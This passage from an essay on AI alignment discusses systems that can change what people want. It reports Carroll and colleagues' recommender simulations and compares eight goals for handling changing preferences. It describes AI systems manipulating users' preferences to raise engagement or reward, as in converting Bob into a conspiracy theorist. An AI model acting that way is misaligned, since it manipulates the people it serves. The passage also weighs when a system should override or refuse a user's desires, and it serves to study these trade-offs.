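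They simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected to see. Users with particular preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by pushing people towards those preferences. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement over time, and another to value each item in three ways and add the results: by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They called the changes under random recommendations "natural preference shifts".

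The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated histories. It includes a short-sighted recommender that considered only the next choice. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
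| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it recommended items that users would have slightly disliked if it had left their preferences alone. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30% and made its recommendations fit users' starting preferences much better.

In practice nobody can see users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices. They used its estimates in place of the true preferences during training, and the penalty still raised the total from 3.36 to 15.52. But their method assumes that we know roughly how preferences lead to choices, and a similar assumption caused trouble for inverse reinforcement learning.

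The improvement in the total is also less impressive than it looks, since the researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise it. They designed the simulation so that a recommender could do better by changing people's preferences, and real users may change in more complicated ways. Carroll and colleagues present their measures as a cautious first step, and agree that we would not want a system that tried to stop people's preferences from changing.

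The penalty would discourage a system from giving heroin to someone who had never wanted it. But the man in the opening example craved heroin before any system interacted with him, so a dose scores well by his starting preferences. The penalty would also discourage a system from introducing someone to an unfamiliar kind of music that she would come to love.

### Choosing among a person's changing preferences

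Perhaps some other choice of preferences would allow good changes and prevent bad ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight possible goals for an AI whose actions can change what a person wants. In one example, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. After three, the total is 100. An AI that maximises the total of his satisfaction at each moment, and plans at least three steps ahead, will convert him.

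The table describes the eight goals and the main weakness of each.

| What the AI tries to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person's preferences at each moment | It may pay to change them |
| Satisfy the preferences the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Satisfy the preferences the person starts with | The person may be unable to change, or may end up miserable |
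| Satisfy the preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help the person develop better ones |
| Satisfy preferences at each moment without altering how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Consider only the next step | Some harmful influence pays off immediately |
| Satisfy one set of preferences that the designers choose | The designers may choose badly |
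| Act only if none of the person's possible preferences favours doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Starting preferences can cause trouble even when they seem admirable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served only his starting preferences would encourage him to become a poet and keep him writing.

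The last goal in the table is the researchers' own attempt to allow good influence. The AI may change what someone wants, but only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the AI's plan at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. The first requirement rules out converting Bob, because he would object beforehand. But suppose the man who craves heroin wants the drug when he passes his dealer's house in the evening and wants to stay clean the next morning. His evening preferences rule out helping him quit, and his morning preferences rule out helping him buy heroin. If those are the only ways to help, the AI must do nothing.

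Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. If designers allow only help that is clearly good by all of a person's preferences, the system may do very little. If they instead decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, they risk harming people by deciding wrongly. The researchers assumed that the AI already knew every preference a person might have and how each would change, so better data would not remove the trade-off.

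They also point out that the same numbers can result from good or bad influence. If Bob hated his first piano lesson and loved every later one, most of us would be glad that somebody made him go. Planning further ahead does not solve this problem either. A system that does so may find that misleading headlines eventually make readers distrust a site, but it also has more time to benefit from converting Bob.

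### The ten cases

The next table applies the rules to the ten cases from the beginning. In each case, the person already has the desire. "Keep" means the system gives the desire full weight, and "discount" means it gives the desire less. No verdict on the phone or the willing addict is marked wrong, because people disagree about those cases.

| Case | Compare with satisfaction | Explain away reward | Follow self-model | Limit repetition | Penalise changes |
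|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger in a famine | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Love of one's child | Discount (wrong) | Keep | Keep | Discount (wrong) | Keep |
| Grief for the dead | No verdict | No verdict | Usually keep | No verdict | Keep |
| The persecuted poet | Discount (wrong) | Keep | Keep | Discount (wrong) | Keep |
| Morning coffee | Keep | Discount (wrong) | Keep | Keep, up to a limit | Keep |
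| An acquired taste for music | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep, up to a limit | Keep, but would have discouraged it (wrong) |
| Opioids for acute pain | Keep | Discount (wrong) | Keep | Wrong if the limit ignores pain | Keep |
| Compulsive phone checking | Discount | Discount | Depends on the person | Discount | Keep |
| The unwilling heroin addict | Discount, unless the dose relieves withdrawal | Discount | Discount | Discount | Keep (wrong) |
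| The willing heroin addict | Keep if he rates it highly | Discount | Keep | Discount | Keep |

Following people's own models produces no clear mistakes here, but that is partly because the people in these cases know themselves fairly well. The rule would fail if we added the gay man who is ashamed of his attraction.

A system could reduce such mistakes by discounting a desire only if it brings little satisfaction and the person also rejects it under their own model. The system would keep the love of a child and the poet's desire to write, because neither person rejects the desire. It would also keep the gay man's desire if he found his relationships deeply satisfying. But if shame spoiled them for him, he might rate them badly, and the system would discount his desire. It would also go on supplying an addict in withdrawal who wanted to quit, because each dose would get a high rating.

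### Feeding a craving or overriding a value

A system may strengthen a craving and damage the rest of a person's life by helping them act on it, but it may also leave a patient in pain or keep a man from someone he loves if it discounts a real value. Designers can make one mistake rarer by accepting more of the other, so they need to compare how much harm each does.

Suppose giving heroin to someone who would be better off without it does 100 units of harm, while refusing someone who really values it does 20. The system should refuse if the chance that the desire is a craving is more than 20/(20 + 100), or about 17%. For a parent's wish to see a child, the harm might be 5 units for wrongly helping and 100 for wrongly refusing. The system should refuse only if it is more than 95% sure that something is wrong with the wish.

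The learner can also wait and ask. Suppose that asking about heroin incurs a loss of 2, and that the answer is right 90% of the time, whether the desire is pathological or ordinary. The table gives the expected loss for each option.

| Chance that the desire is a craving | Help now | Refuse now | Ask, then follow the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| 90% | 90 | 2 | 11.2 |

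Asking is best when the system is unsure, and refusing is best when it is confident that the desire is a craving. But these figures depend on the assumption that the answer is usually right. If craving makes a willing addict insist that heroin is worth it, asking him again during the craving adds little information. The system would learn more by asking him at different times and comparing his answers with the precautions he takes.

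The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on how the system refuses. If it only declines to order heroin, the man can still buy it himself, but if it locks his door, he loses the chance to correct its mistake. An unsure system should therefore prefer steps he can undo, such as a delay he can cancel the next morning. It should be especially reluctant to create a strong new desire, because he may then no longer want to undo the change.

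Doing nothing can be a mistake too. If the man asked in the morning for help avoiding his dealer's street, a system that stayed silent in the evening because his preferences conflicted would make it easier for him to relapse. It could remind him of his request and suggest another way home, and still let him go where he likes. The starving woman needs a quicker response. Giving her a loaf of bread does little harm if the system has misjudged her, and she could die while it waits to be sure.
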